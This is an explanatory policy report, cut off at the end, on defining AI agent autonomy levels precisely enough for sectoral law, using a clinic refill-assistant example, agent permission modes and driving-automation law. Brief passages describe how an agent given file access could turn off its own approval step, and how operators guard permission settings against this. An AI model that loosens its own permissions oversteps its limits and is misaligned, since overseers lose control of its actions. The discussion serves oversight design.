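# Defining autonomy levels for AI agents precisely enough for sectoral law to enforce

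## What is an AI agent's autonomy, and what must a legal definition of it do?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions such as searching a database, sending an email or placing an order. Its autonomy is how far it does this without human involvement. Several researchers and governments have proposed grading agents by autonomy, much as engineers grade cars by driving automation, so that the law could treat the grades differently. A regulator of medicine or finance could then leave alone a tool that answers questions, set conditions for an assistant that drafts work for a person to approve, and restrict an agent that finishes the work by itself.

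Such a scheme needs a definition, but no universally accepted one exists, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), by staff of CNIL, the French data protection authority. The paper attributes part of the confusion to marketing labels and cites *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that collects around ten competing definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two leading AI companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that a language model direct its own steps and tool use. A program that runs a fixed sequence of steps overnight could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

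### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is a model together with the software, tools, permissions and interface through which people use it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and found that the line between models and systems was often blurred. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and treating everything else as part of the system, including the standing instructions that an operator writes for the model.

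The distinction between the model and the system matters because only the system can act. Sun and colleagues give the example of a game-playing program, in which the model produces a probability for each possible move and the surrounding software makes the move. Agents built on language models work the same way. The model issues a tool call, which is a request to run a search, execute code or send an order, and the software around the model (the scaffold) carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends.

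An agent is therefore a kind of system and never a model by itself. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five properties that mark it out:

- it breaks a goal into smaller tasks
- it calls outside tools
- it carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one
- it changes things outside itself
- it adjusts its plan to the results

They also point out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not define an agent. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but that phrase covers every level and sets no cut-off.

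### Autonomy, agency, capability and permission

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the involvement of its user, who may be another AI agent. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead defines autonomy in terms of human intervention. Asking another agent for approval therefore counts as user involvement under the first definition but not as human intervention under the second. A law meant to keep people in charge needs the second definition, which this report uses from here on.

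An agent's capability, meaning what it can do when allowed to try, is separate from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues observe that a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unsupervised on simple tasks. Legal texts often fail to make this distinction. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, found that their definitions consistently conflate what a model can do with how an agent is built.

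There is also some evidence from use that an agent's autonomy depends on more than its model's capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents, many of them in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the findings posted to an online forum, the time that Claude Code worked before stopping in its longest sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The time rose smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could work with more autonomy than people give them. These are a company's figures about its own product, and they concern programming, but they suggest that a regulator who tested only the model would learn little about how independently a given firm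 runs it.

The firm decides an agent's permissions, meaning what the agent may do in a given deployment, both technically and under the organisation's rules. A clinic can withhold the password to its ordering system, which prevents the agent from sending orders. It can instead supply the password and instruct staff to check every order, but the agent could then still send an order that nobody has checked.

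People most often confuse autonomy with agency. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, where "intention" means only an impetus for action. In their example, an agent can only call a calculator, but it runs all day in the background, processing large volumes of sums with nobody watching. It has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that can use many tools but often stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

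A law that classified agents by autonomy alone would put the background calculator in a stricter class than an agent that has access to a bank account but asks before each payment. Few legislators would want that, so the law must specify which actions it covers as well as how much human involvement it requires.

An invented case makes the differences easier to follow. A clinic uses a single model to help with repeat prescriptions, and it can set up this refill assistant in five ways:

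- Configuration A answers a clinician's question from text that the clinician supplies.
- Configuration B drafts a refill order, which a clinician must sign.
- Configuration C carries out all the steps and asks for approval of the final order only.
- Configuration D sends orders without approval, while a clinician can read a log and stop it.
- Configuration E also decides when to start and which patients to handle, and it delegates work to other agents.

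C and D can share the same model, tools and passwords. A single approval step separates them, so a rule about human approval would distinguish them where a rule that counted tools would not. B and C both end with a clinician's consent to the order, but in C the system has already picked the records to consult and settled every question along the way, and the clinician sees only the outcome.

### What a law can attach to a threshold

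The most severe consequence is a ban. Feng and colleagues cite researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. A narrower ban could forbid only some uses, as when San Francisco and Boston barred their authorities from using facial recognition for law enforcement. In the clinic, a ban on sending prescriptions without approval would rule out D and E but not the model itself.

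A legislator could instead require a licence. The closest detailed proposal is the autonomy certificate of Feng and colleagues. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. A change to any of these could void the certificate, so a clinic that gave its assistant a new tool for editing patient records might have to apply again.

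A duty of human approval leaves the product on the market and regulates it at the point where it acts. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which is guidance for organisations, takes this approach. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, it advises them to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools, and to define checkpoints at which a human must approve. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, want the law to require human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard where decisions affect jobs, housing, healthcare or finance. They add that review counts only if the reviewer has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm, and that approval is otherwise nominal. It is hard to verify that a reviewer has all three.

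The law can also permit every configuration and shift liability depending on which one is used. Artzt and deVadoss argue that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review. On this view, a clinic that switched from B to D would take on responsibility that had rested at least partly with the clinician who signed. Their article proposes a change to current law.

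### Why the rule is likely to be sectoral

Sectoral law, which governs a single field such as medicine or transport, is a likelier place for an autonomy threshold than a general AI law. Most agents share a similar design, but Nannini and colleagues hold that an agent's legal position in the EU depends on the domain in which it works, the kind of outside action it takes, and whose rights that action affects. An agent that ranks job applicants falls into the AI Act's high-risk class. One that answers customers' questions faces mainly transparency duties, but it too becomes high-risk if a firm connects it to decisions about credit or insurance.

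Sectoral law also provides a list of the actions that matter, which the calculator example showed to be missing. Medical law already regulates prescribing and employment law regulates hiring, and the authorities in these fields inspect records of both. A legislator who writes "no system may issue a prescription unless a clinician has approved it" does not have to define an agent.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to list its agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons, and that classifying the agent's architecture is secondary. If such a list is enough, an autonomy level may add nothing. The refill assistant suggests that a level does add something, since C and D would produce nearly the same list but differ in whether a person stands between the model's output and the patient. Sectoral definitions also have a drawback, because an assistant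 that handles both prescriptions and staff rotas may have to satisfy two definitions written by two authorities.

### Four requirements for an enforceable definition

In any sector, a firm must be able to tell in advance whether the rule covers it. EU law requires this under the principle of legal certainty, and US law under the vagueness doctrine, which invalidates a statute if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) concludes from these principles that legal definitions must be precise. He finds that the usual definitions of AI are not precise enough, because many of them compare AI with human intelligence, which is itself in dispute.

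A regulator must be able to check whether a system meets the definition using evidence it can obtain. Schuett calls this practicability and says the Turing test fails it, because no court could run one each time it had to decide whether a system counts as AI. Sun and colleagues ask that every element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documentable. An element such as "a clinician approved this order before it went out" comes close to meeting that requirement, while "the system exercises independent judgement" does not.

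A legal definition of autonomy must classify a system the same way whatever labels a firm gives the product or the people overseeing it. A firm that profits from advertising its product as an "agent" has a reason to call it a copilot or a workflow once the word "agent" triggers legal duties. Similarly, if a law exempts systems with a "human reviewer", a firm can give an employee that title but allow only three seconds to review each case.

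The definition must also keep working as technology changes. The standard advice is to describe what a system does and leave out how. A threshold that named language models, for instance, would stop applying as soon as developers moved to another technology.

### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and the conflicts between the requirements

A definition can meet all four requirements and still cover too much or too little. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation. Schuett's example is a rule for machines that can physically manipulate their surroundings, which would apply to vending machines as well as industrial robots. A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that need regulation. For example, some definitions of AI require a system to achieve its goals, which would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that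 failure is what makes the car dangerous.

Legislators have to choose which of these errors to risk. In *SB 1106* (2026), its analysis of a California bill to define agentic AI, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that definitions of umbrella concepts should be "both simple and broad". A simple definition lets businesses and courts tell whether a statute applies without working through technical questions of design. Breadth matters because a narrow definition may miss a system that raises the same concerns with a different architecture, and because later laws can narrow a broad term more easily than widen a narrow one. The committee had in mind California's definition of artificial intelligence, which took effect in January 2025 and eighteen months later appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes.

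Breadth helps a definition last, and it lets the maker of an obvious agent quickly see that the definition applies. But it does not help a regulator who has to separate one grade from another. The committee's sample wording includes systems that act "autonomously or semi-autonomously", which would seem to cover C, D and E. That is tolerable in the California bill, where the definition only adds agents to a state inventory and a risk analysis, and including a system by mistake creates some paperwork for an official. Under a ban, the same mistake would take a lawful product off the market. A definition with heavier consequences therefore has to be narrower and more exact, and is likely to go out of date sooner.

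One way to ease this conflict is for the statute to fix the outer boundary and for secondary rules, which are easier to amend, to set the finer classes, as Sun and colleagues recommend. Casey and Lemley (2019), in *You Might Be a Robot*, go further and would have courts decide case by case what counts as a robot. Where a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and to treat it as short-lived. They argue from past laws that were aimed at one target and inadvertently affected others. But a firm that must wait for a judgment cannot know beforehand whether the law covers its product. Schuett does not dispute that courts may be better placed to develop a precise definition. He treats the choice as a matter of legal tradition, since civil law scholars tend to favour definitions in statutes and common law scholars are more used to definitions that courts develop. He objects to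 a statute that leaves its central term vague and relies on the courts to define it, because this only passes the problem to judges, whose case law would have to meet the same requirements.

Ease of checking also conflicts with resistance to relabelling. The easiest evidence for a regulator to check is a document, such as a manual, a list of permissions or a form with a space for a signature. A firm can produce all of these before launch, but it can also write them to suit the rule. Records of what happened are harder to tailor. A log showing that a clinician approved two hundred refills in four minutes is better evidence about configuration C than its manual, but the log exists only after the clinic has started using the system.

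## Why can one model be a tool in one product and an agent in another?

Engineers call a single run of a language model, from input text to output text, an inference. Everything else an agent does happens in the scaffold. In the clinic's refill assistant, only a few changes to the scaffold separate a program that answers questions from one that sends prescriptions by itself.

### From one inference to a system that starts its own work

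In configuration A, a clinician pastes a patient's medication list and the clinic's refill policy into a window and asks whether a blood pressure drug is due for renewal. The scaffold sends this text to the model and displays the reply, without changing anything outside the system.

Configuration B adds a tool call. When the clinician opens a patient's record, the scaffold sends it to the model with a description of one tool, which fills in a draft order. The model can now reply with a tool call that gives the drug, the dose and the quantity. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, so the scaffold writes the draft into a form. A clinician must sign the order before it leaves the clinic. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, are the same as in A, and only its input is different.

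Configuration C adds the execution loop. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the software appends each tool's output to the earlier text and sends the longer text back to the model, until the model replies without a tool call. In the clinic, a clinician asks the assistant to handle one patient's request. The model might first call for the medication list, then for the latest kidney test, then for a check against a drug that the patient started last month. It settles the dose and the pharmacy and finally requests that the order go out. In outline, the scaffold runs this program:

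```
text = the task + descriptions of the tools
repeat:
    reply = model(text)
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    if the tool call is "send order": ask the clinician, stop on refusal
    result = run the tool call
    text = text + reply + result
```

The weights are still the same, but nobody can now list the system's steps beforehand. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) treats this as a critical property of the loop, whose length, cost and path depend on what happens as it runs. The loop ends when the task is complete, a resource limit is reached or the platform intervenes.

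The approval step is one line of the program, and the loop works without it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists asking the user for permission as an optional step before sensitive tools run. Deleting the line gives configuration D, where the log and the stop button help only if someone is watching. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), this step may be the only difference between copilots and autonomous agents in general.

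Configuration E adds a trigger and more tools. Every night the scaffold starts the loop with an instruction to deal with prescriptions about to run out. The model's replies determine which patients to handle and when the next run should start, and they can start other agents, such as one to message patients and one to ask pharmacies about stock. Triggers like this are already common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found six business platforms whose agents can start from an event, such as a new email, and finish with no human involvement.

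E starts its own work only in a limited sense, since someone at the clinic installed the trigger. In *Mind the Gap*, Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego object to a bank's claim that its system shows "initiative", because the system acts only when triggered by an event that a person programmed. That describes the software correctly, but the clinician who arrives in the morning did not ask for any of the orders that E sent overnight, and a rule requiring a human request for each order would separate E from D.

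The model still matters to some extent, because it has to produce usable tool calls and a product maker may restrict a mode to certain models. Anthropic, for instance, does not offer the more independent "auto" mode of its programming agent Claude Code with its older models. Scaffolds can also work with different models. The Codex scaffold, for example, is not tied to a particular language model, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). A regulator who knows only the model therefore cannot infer the mode, or vice versa.

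The loop can also be hard to see from outside. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that some tools run in the customer's own software, while others, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers and return their results within the same response. If the clinic switched on web search in configuration A, its software would record one request and one answer, however many searches the model had run in between.

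### Current products with several modes

Claude Code shows the whole range in a single product. With a model that supports auto mode, a user can choose among six permission modes, which Anthropic describes roughly as follows:

| Mode | What happens when the agent is about to act |
|---|---|
| Plan | It reads files and writes a plan; edits normally wait until a person approves the plan |
| Manual | It asks a person before most edits, commands and network access |
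| Accept edits | It edits files in the working folder without asking, but still asks before most other commands |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions in place of the person |
| Don't ask | Pre-approved actions run, and the software refuses anything that would need a person's approval |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs at once |

Plan mode resembles configuration B, Manual mode is a stricter form of C, and Bypass permissions is close to D. Auto mode is harder to place because another model checks the agent's actions. Under a definition of autonomy that counts only human intervention, auto mode belongs with D for every action that no person sees.

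Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, offers a similar choice for GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three levels that a user picks for each session: manual approval, approval by a model that assesses each tool call, and no approval. The agent menu also includes an "Ask" mode, which GitHub recommends for questions about code and which resembles configuration A. The names of these settings change so quickly that a statute referring to "permission levels" would have needed an amendment within the year. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) presented "Autopilot", in which agents approve their own actions, as one of three permission levels. Microsoft's later documentation calls it an agent mode and says it is a permission level only in an older version of the software that the company is withdrawing.

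In other products, the mode changes without the user changing a setting. Staufer and colleagues observe that a single ChatGPT window can answer a question or carry out a task on the web, so a user may not know in advance which requests will have effects outside the conversation.

### Is autonomy a structure or a degree?

Osmond and Jego argue that autonomy is a structural change, from one inference to an execution loop with tools, and that regulators are wrong to treat it as a matter of degree. They criticize the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and Singapore's general AI governance framework for describing autonomy in terms of levels or how far a human is involved.

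They argue that a developer turns a chatbot into an agent by writing a loop that reads the model's text as a command, executes the command and feeds back the result. Without that loop, even an unsupervised chatbot only produces text. A scale from fully manual to fully autonomous hides the decision to build the loop by placing chatbots and agents on the same line. The model's power is also a poor guide to its agency. In their comparison, the most advanced model has no agency if it only generates text, while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal. They also warn that a regulator who reserved the term "agentic" for levels 4 and 5 of a scale would exempt level 3 systems that already have the loop and the tools.

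A test based on the loop would have practical advantages. An inspector could apply it by reading the scaffold's code to see whether it contains a loop with tools, and the result would not depend on how carefully anyone supervises the system. In the clinic, the test would separate configurations A and B from the other three.

The loop alone would not distinguish C, D and E, and a medical regulator is likely to care most about the differences among them. A system that waits for a clinician would fall into the same class as one that sends orders overnight. Osmond and Jego provide the best evidence against relying only on the loop. In the same passage, they describe autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the execution of a function call. By that description, D has autonomy over the final order and C does not, although both run the same loop. A designer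 can also require confirmation for some actions and not for others, so autonomy in this sense can vary by degree.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with an agent that wrote messages on a participant's behalf. In one condition, the agent needed approval for every message. In another, it needed approval only when the software detected potentially sensitive information. In the last, it sent everything while the participant watched. It would be odd to say that the agent had the same autonomy in all three conditions.

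In some simple cases, the presence of a loop is also a poor indicator of harm. If the clinic removed the signature from configuration B, one inference would produce one tool call, and a patient would receive a drug that no clinician had approved, without any loop. An assistant that searches the medical literature for forty steps and returns a summary does run in a loop, but it alters nothing.

Whether a human is absent cannot replace the loop as the only test either, because it doesn't show what a system is permitted to do. Claude Code consults nobody in "Don't ask" mode and almost nobody in "Bypass permissions" mode, but "Don't ask" blocks whatever the organisation has not approved in advance, while "Bypass permissions" blocks very little. Similarly, two clinics could both run D, one allowing it to renew only a short list of low-risk drugs and the other allowing it to prescribe anything.

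The disagreement shrinks once these properties have separate names. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* separates autonomy from the "agentic loop", the cycle that distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow, and from the "action space", which is everything the agent can reach. Osmond and Jego have a good case that the loop marks a difference in kind, but it does not follow that autonomy has no degrees, as they also claim. A law that depends only on whether a product is an agent can use the loop as its test. A law about prescriptions that reach patients without human review has to cover the approval step and the permissions, and it may not need to mention the loop.

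### Who can change the mode?

A model's developer can change the mode when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic reserves the ability to turn auto mode off remotely, in which case sessions start in Manual mode. When auto mode launched, users had to enable it with a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Later versions made it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code. Users who had saved a different preference generally kept it, but for users who had never chosen a mode, installing an update could mean that a model began handling most approvals. The software displays a notice the first time this happens.

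The firm that builds the product decides which tools the model has and whether the loop includes an approval step. This firm is often not the model's developer, since almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. In their comparison of two products, ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval at sensitive points such as checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carried on by itself once a user had started it.

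An organisation that deploys an agent can limit which autonomy settings its users can choose. Administrators can disable Claude Code's auto mode, and Microsoft lets organisations block permission levels, which stay visible in the menu but cannot be selected. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with three settings, called assist, approve and autopilot. It reports that the platform's operators kept "approve" as the default and had not moved any class of action to autopilot.

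They also had to protect the setting from the agent. Their agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because writing there could change the agents' own permissions. Claude Code's reviewing model has a similar rule against the agent sending keystrokes to the agent's own interface. If a clinic gave its assistant access to the file that stores the approval setting, it would have to consider whether the assistant could turn C into D.

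Users can change the mode most easily. In Claude Code, they can press Shift+Tab or pick an option in the approval prompt that accepts the command and switches the session to auto mode. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, Osmani (2026) considers it normal to move between levels of supervision a few times within one task.

Even a product set up for healthcare may leave this choice to the user. Anthropic's configuration for organisations subject to HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data, starts sessions in Manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. Auto mode and Bypass permissions stay available, and the terminal displays the keys for switching. This does not breach HIPAA, which concerns data and does not require human approval of an agent's actions. But the default setting would give a medical regulator only weak evidence of approval, because a single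 employee can change it in a second.

How the software enforces a restriction matters as much as who sets it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined commercial agents and research prototypes and found wide variation in how they apply users' permissions. It describes fixed rules as more predictable than guardrails that rely on a model. Claude Code has both. If a user types "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewing model will treat this as a limit, but the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. A rule in the settings that denies the action is not lost this way. If the clinic's approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the assistant's instructions, C might turn into D without anyone deciding to change it.

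### Providers, deployers and downloadable weights

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers of those systems. In the wording that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) analyses, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, and a provider can also be a deployer. The roles are easiest to apply when the provider fixes what the product does before the deployer receives it. But in the clinic, the setting that separates C from D may change long after the purchase.

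Nannini and colleagues explain that a model and the agent built on it are separate regulated objects, which may have different providers. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) applies this rule to a company that builds an internal tool on Meta's downloadable Llama model and offers it to staff under the company's own name, which makes the company a provider. A clinic that assembled configuration D for itself would likewise be both provider and deployer. Osmond and Jego say that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down for agents. In their example, a deployer takes a model with downloadable weights, wraps it in an execution loop from LangChain, a library for building agents, and connects it to a live database. They find no clear framework in the Act for attributing liability for the result, but they overstate the problem because they equate the provider with the model's creator.

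The case is harder when the vendor sells configuration C with a setting that turns off the approval step, and the clinic uses that setting. If the assistant counts as high-risk, Article 25 of the Act transfers the provider's duties to a deployer who makes a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If the vendor's assessment covered both settings, the vendor has foreseen the change, and the clinic would probably remain a deployer even though it had removed the only person between the model and the patient. If the assessment covered C alone, using the setting might make the clinic a provider, so the clinic's legal position would depend on what the vendor wrote in its assessment.

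Deployers have a reason to stay below this threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a firm might adjust a system through prompts instead of retraining so that it can argue it made no substantial modification, even when both methods have the same effect. Turning off an approval step is a smaller technical change than either method.

The European Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Adding a loop uses no training compute, so it does not make the firm a new model's provider under this test. Sun and colleagues' proposed definitions do not specify how much change creates a new model.

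Placing every duty on the model's developer would not work well either. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, developers are better placed than later firms to prevent a model from reproducing sensitive training data, but they cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of architecture, tools and surroundings. Firms that sell tools for building agents face a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on HubSpot, a business software platform, as a joint product because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customers cannot inspect the model. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but customers can set up agents that run in the background without approval.

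A developer that releases a model's weights for download cannot control whether the model is used as a tool or an agent. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design in which Ollama runs the model and a separate program, OpenClaw, supplies the agent's runtime, so a user can replace either one without rebuilding the other. A clinic could assemble configuration E this way on its own server, and the model's developer could not switch it off or even know that it existed. A law that made developers responsible for autonomy would have to treat every downloadable model as a potential configuration E, including copies that only answer questions, or exempt them all.

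A duty on the organisation that runs the system avoids that choice. The AI Act may already apply to such organisations. *Responsible AI in Business* concludes that a firm hosting a language model on its own servers for its employees is generally a provider under the Act, though it calls this a borderline case. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt.

A regulator would still have to decide which mode counts when one product offers several. Staufer and colleagues recorded the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure on each platform in their index. If the law did the same, a regulator could classify a product before it goes on sale, but Claude Code would be classed by its Bypass permissions mode even if a clinic kept approvals on. Classifying by the mode in use would reflect the clinic's choice, but the regulator would need a reliable record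 of the setting when each order went out. A vendor could simplify the question by selling the clinic a version of C that has no switch.

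## How did transport law make levels of automation enforceable?

The problem of changing modes arose with cars before it arose with software agents, because a driver can steer by hand on one road and let the car drive itself on the next. Engineers describe these modes with J3016, an SAE International document that defines six levels of driving automation. China and California have used these levels in their rules, while the UK and Germany wrote their own legal tests.

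### What the six levels measure

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the edition of J3016 from which most current discussion derives. It starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task excludes choosing a destination or a departure time.

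The scheme also defines a fallback, which is the response when the automation fails or reaches the limits of its design. Somebody must then take over the driving or bring the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder. The last concept, the operational design domain, is the set of conditions for which the developer built a feature. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, gives the examples of freeway traffic jams and a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

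The levels follow from who does what, and where:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system (one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
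| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The most important boundary for the law lies between levels 2 and 3. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE Update, 2022), a chart for the general public, says that a person at level 2 is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. At level 3 the person in the driver's seat is no longer driving, but must respond to the car's request to intervene. SAE International (2026) revised J3016 in September and gave the levels plainer short descriptions. Level 3 is now automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". According to the revision, J3016 is not a safety standard.

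### Why a level is hard to enforce by itself

A level describes the feature that is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels. In SAE International's example, a car has cruise control at level 1, motorway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4. The driver can also switch everything off and drive at level 0. The same approach would classify each Claude Code session by its permission mode.

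The manufacturer decides a feature's level. J3016 describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured", because no complete set of tests could verify which one a feature has. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what it told users about their role, not on how users actually behave. Someone who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature is still responsible for the fallback. A level 4 feature on a test vehicle stays at level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it.

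This makes sense for engineers, who need to know what role a design gives to the user, but it creates a difficulty for regulators, because a firm that chooses the level also chooses which rules apply. The level of the refill assistant's configuration D, which sends orders without approval, would depend on its manual. The same software would resemble level 2 if the manual instructed the clinician to watch the log constantly, and level 4 if it instructed the clinician to get on with other work.

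SAE International describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", so level 4 is not better or more sophisticated than level 3, and a level of 2.5 is meaningless. The numbers rise as the system takes over more of the driving, but they do not measure danger. A level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around a company campus could pose less risk than a level 2 feature on a fast road. A law that imposed stricter duties at each higher level would need a separate reason to think that risk rises with the level.

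### The UK's self-driving test

The UK Parliament distinguished cars that drive themselves from cars that assist a driver. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if it was designed or adapted with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally using that feature.

A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". It travels safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The assessment depends on where and in what circumstances the vehicle travels, so a car can pass for motorways but fail for towns.

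The first condition, like J3016, depends on what the manufacturer intends the vehicle to do. Under the second, the Secretary of State, not the manufacturer, decides whether the vehicle can do it, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Ministers must frame those principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a liability scale for AI agents modelled on the UK's approach. It describes the 2024 Act and an earlier Act of 2018 as using "a classification scheme based on levels of autonomy". That description is misleading, because the provisions that create the 2024 scheme contain no SAE levels, and the only "level" in them is a level of safety. The test in the 2018 Act is likewise whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. Interface is right that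 responsibility moves away from the occupant once a car crosses the threshold, but there is only one threshold, with no grades below it.

The Act divides self-driving features into two kinds. A "user-in-charge" feature needs a person in the vehicle who could take control, while a "no-user-in-charge" feature does not. Each authorisation must specify which kind the feature is, how to switch it on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which it passes the test. If a vehicle has several authorised features, it must be possible to tell at any moment which one is on.

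Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a person or company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the test. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation without this entity's agreement if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. When a vehicle travels with no user in charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

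According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge is immune from criminal liability for the way the car drives itself. The user must still be awake, in the driving seat and fit to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. techUK's *Law Commission releases new report on legal framework for Automated Vehicles* explains why the bodies that proposed the law wanted a sharp line between driver assistance and self-driving. A very good assistance feature may look much like self-driving, but people whose attention has moved elsewhere cannot be legally accountable for failing to notice a problem.

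The UK scheme can also demand more than J3016 does at level 3. If a car has to be able to ask its user to take over, the rules must require it to give the user enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with a user who never responds. J3016 does not always require a level 3 feature to deal safely with an unresponsive user. A manufacturer could therefore design a feature that meets J3016's definition of level 3 and still fail to get it authorised.

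How well this works in practice is not yet known. An official July 2024 version of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marked the whole authorisation scheme as not yet in force, and ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect. The government later said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Germany's highly, fully and autonomous driving functions

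Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow "highly or fully automated" driving functions. Section 1a defines them by what the equipment must be able to do: steer and control speed, obey traffic rules, let the driver override it at any time, recognise when the driver needs to take over, and give enough warning. It must also alert a driver who uses it in a way that contradicts the manufacturer's system description. That description must include the manufacturer's binding declaration that the vehicle meets these requirements. J3016 relies on the manufacturer's design intent, and the declaration turns that intent into a statement that a court can hold against the firm.

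Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the function are no longer met. The person who switched the function on still counts as the driver. In the UK, by contrast, the user-in-charge is not responsible for how the car drives while the feature is on.

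The wording also shows why borrowing labels is risky. A "fully automated" function in German law still requires a driver who must take over on request, whereas SAE International's 2021 edition reserves "full driving automation" for level 5, which needs no driver.

Section 63a requires the car to store the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, when the system prompts the driver to take over, and when a technical fault occurs. After a crash, an investigator can therefore establish whether the driver or the system was supposed to be driving without relying on anyone's memory. If the law required the refill assistant to keep an equivalent record, the record would show each time the clinic switched approvals on or off and each time the assistant requested a decision.

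A second amendment, in 2021, added rules for vehicles with an "autonomous driving function", which operate without a driver inside a defined area. The Federal Motor Transport Authority issues the operating permit, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres from outside the vehicle. These vehicles correspond roughly to level 4, but the statute describes them by the absence of a driver, the approved area and the supervisor's powers.

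### Rules that use the numbers, and a rule that uses a pedal

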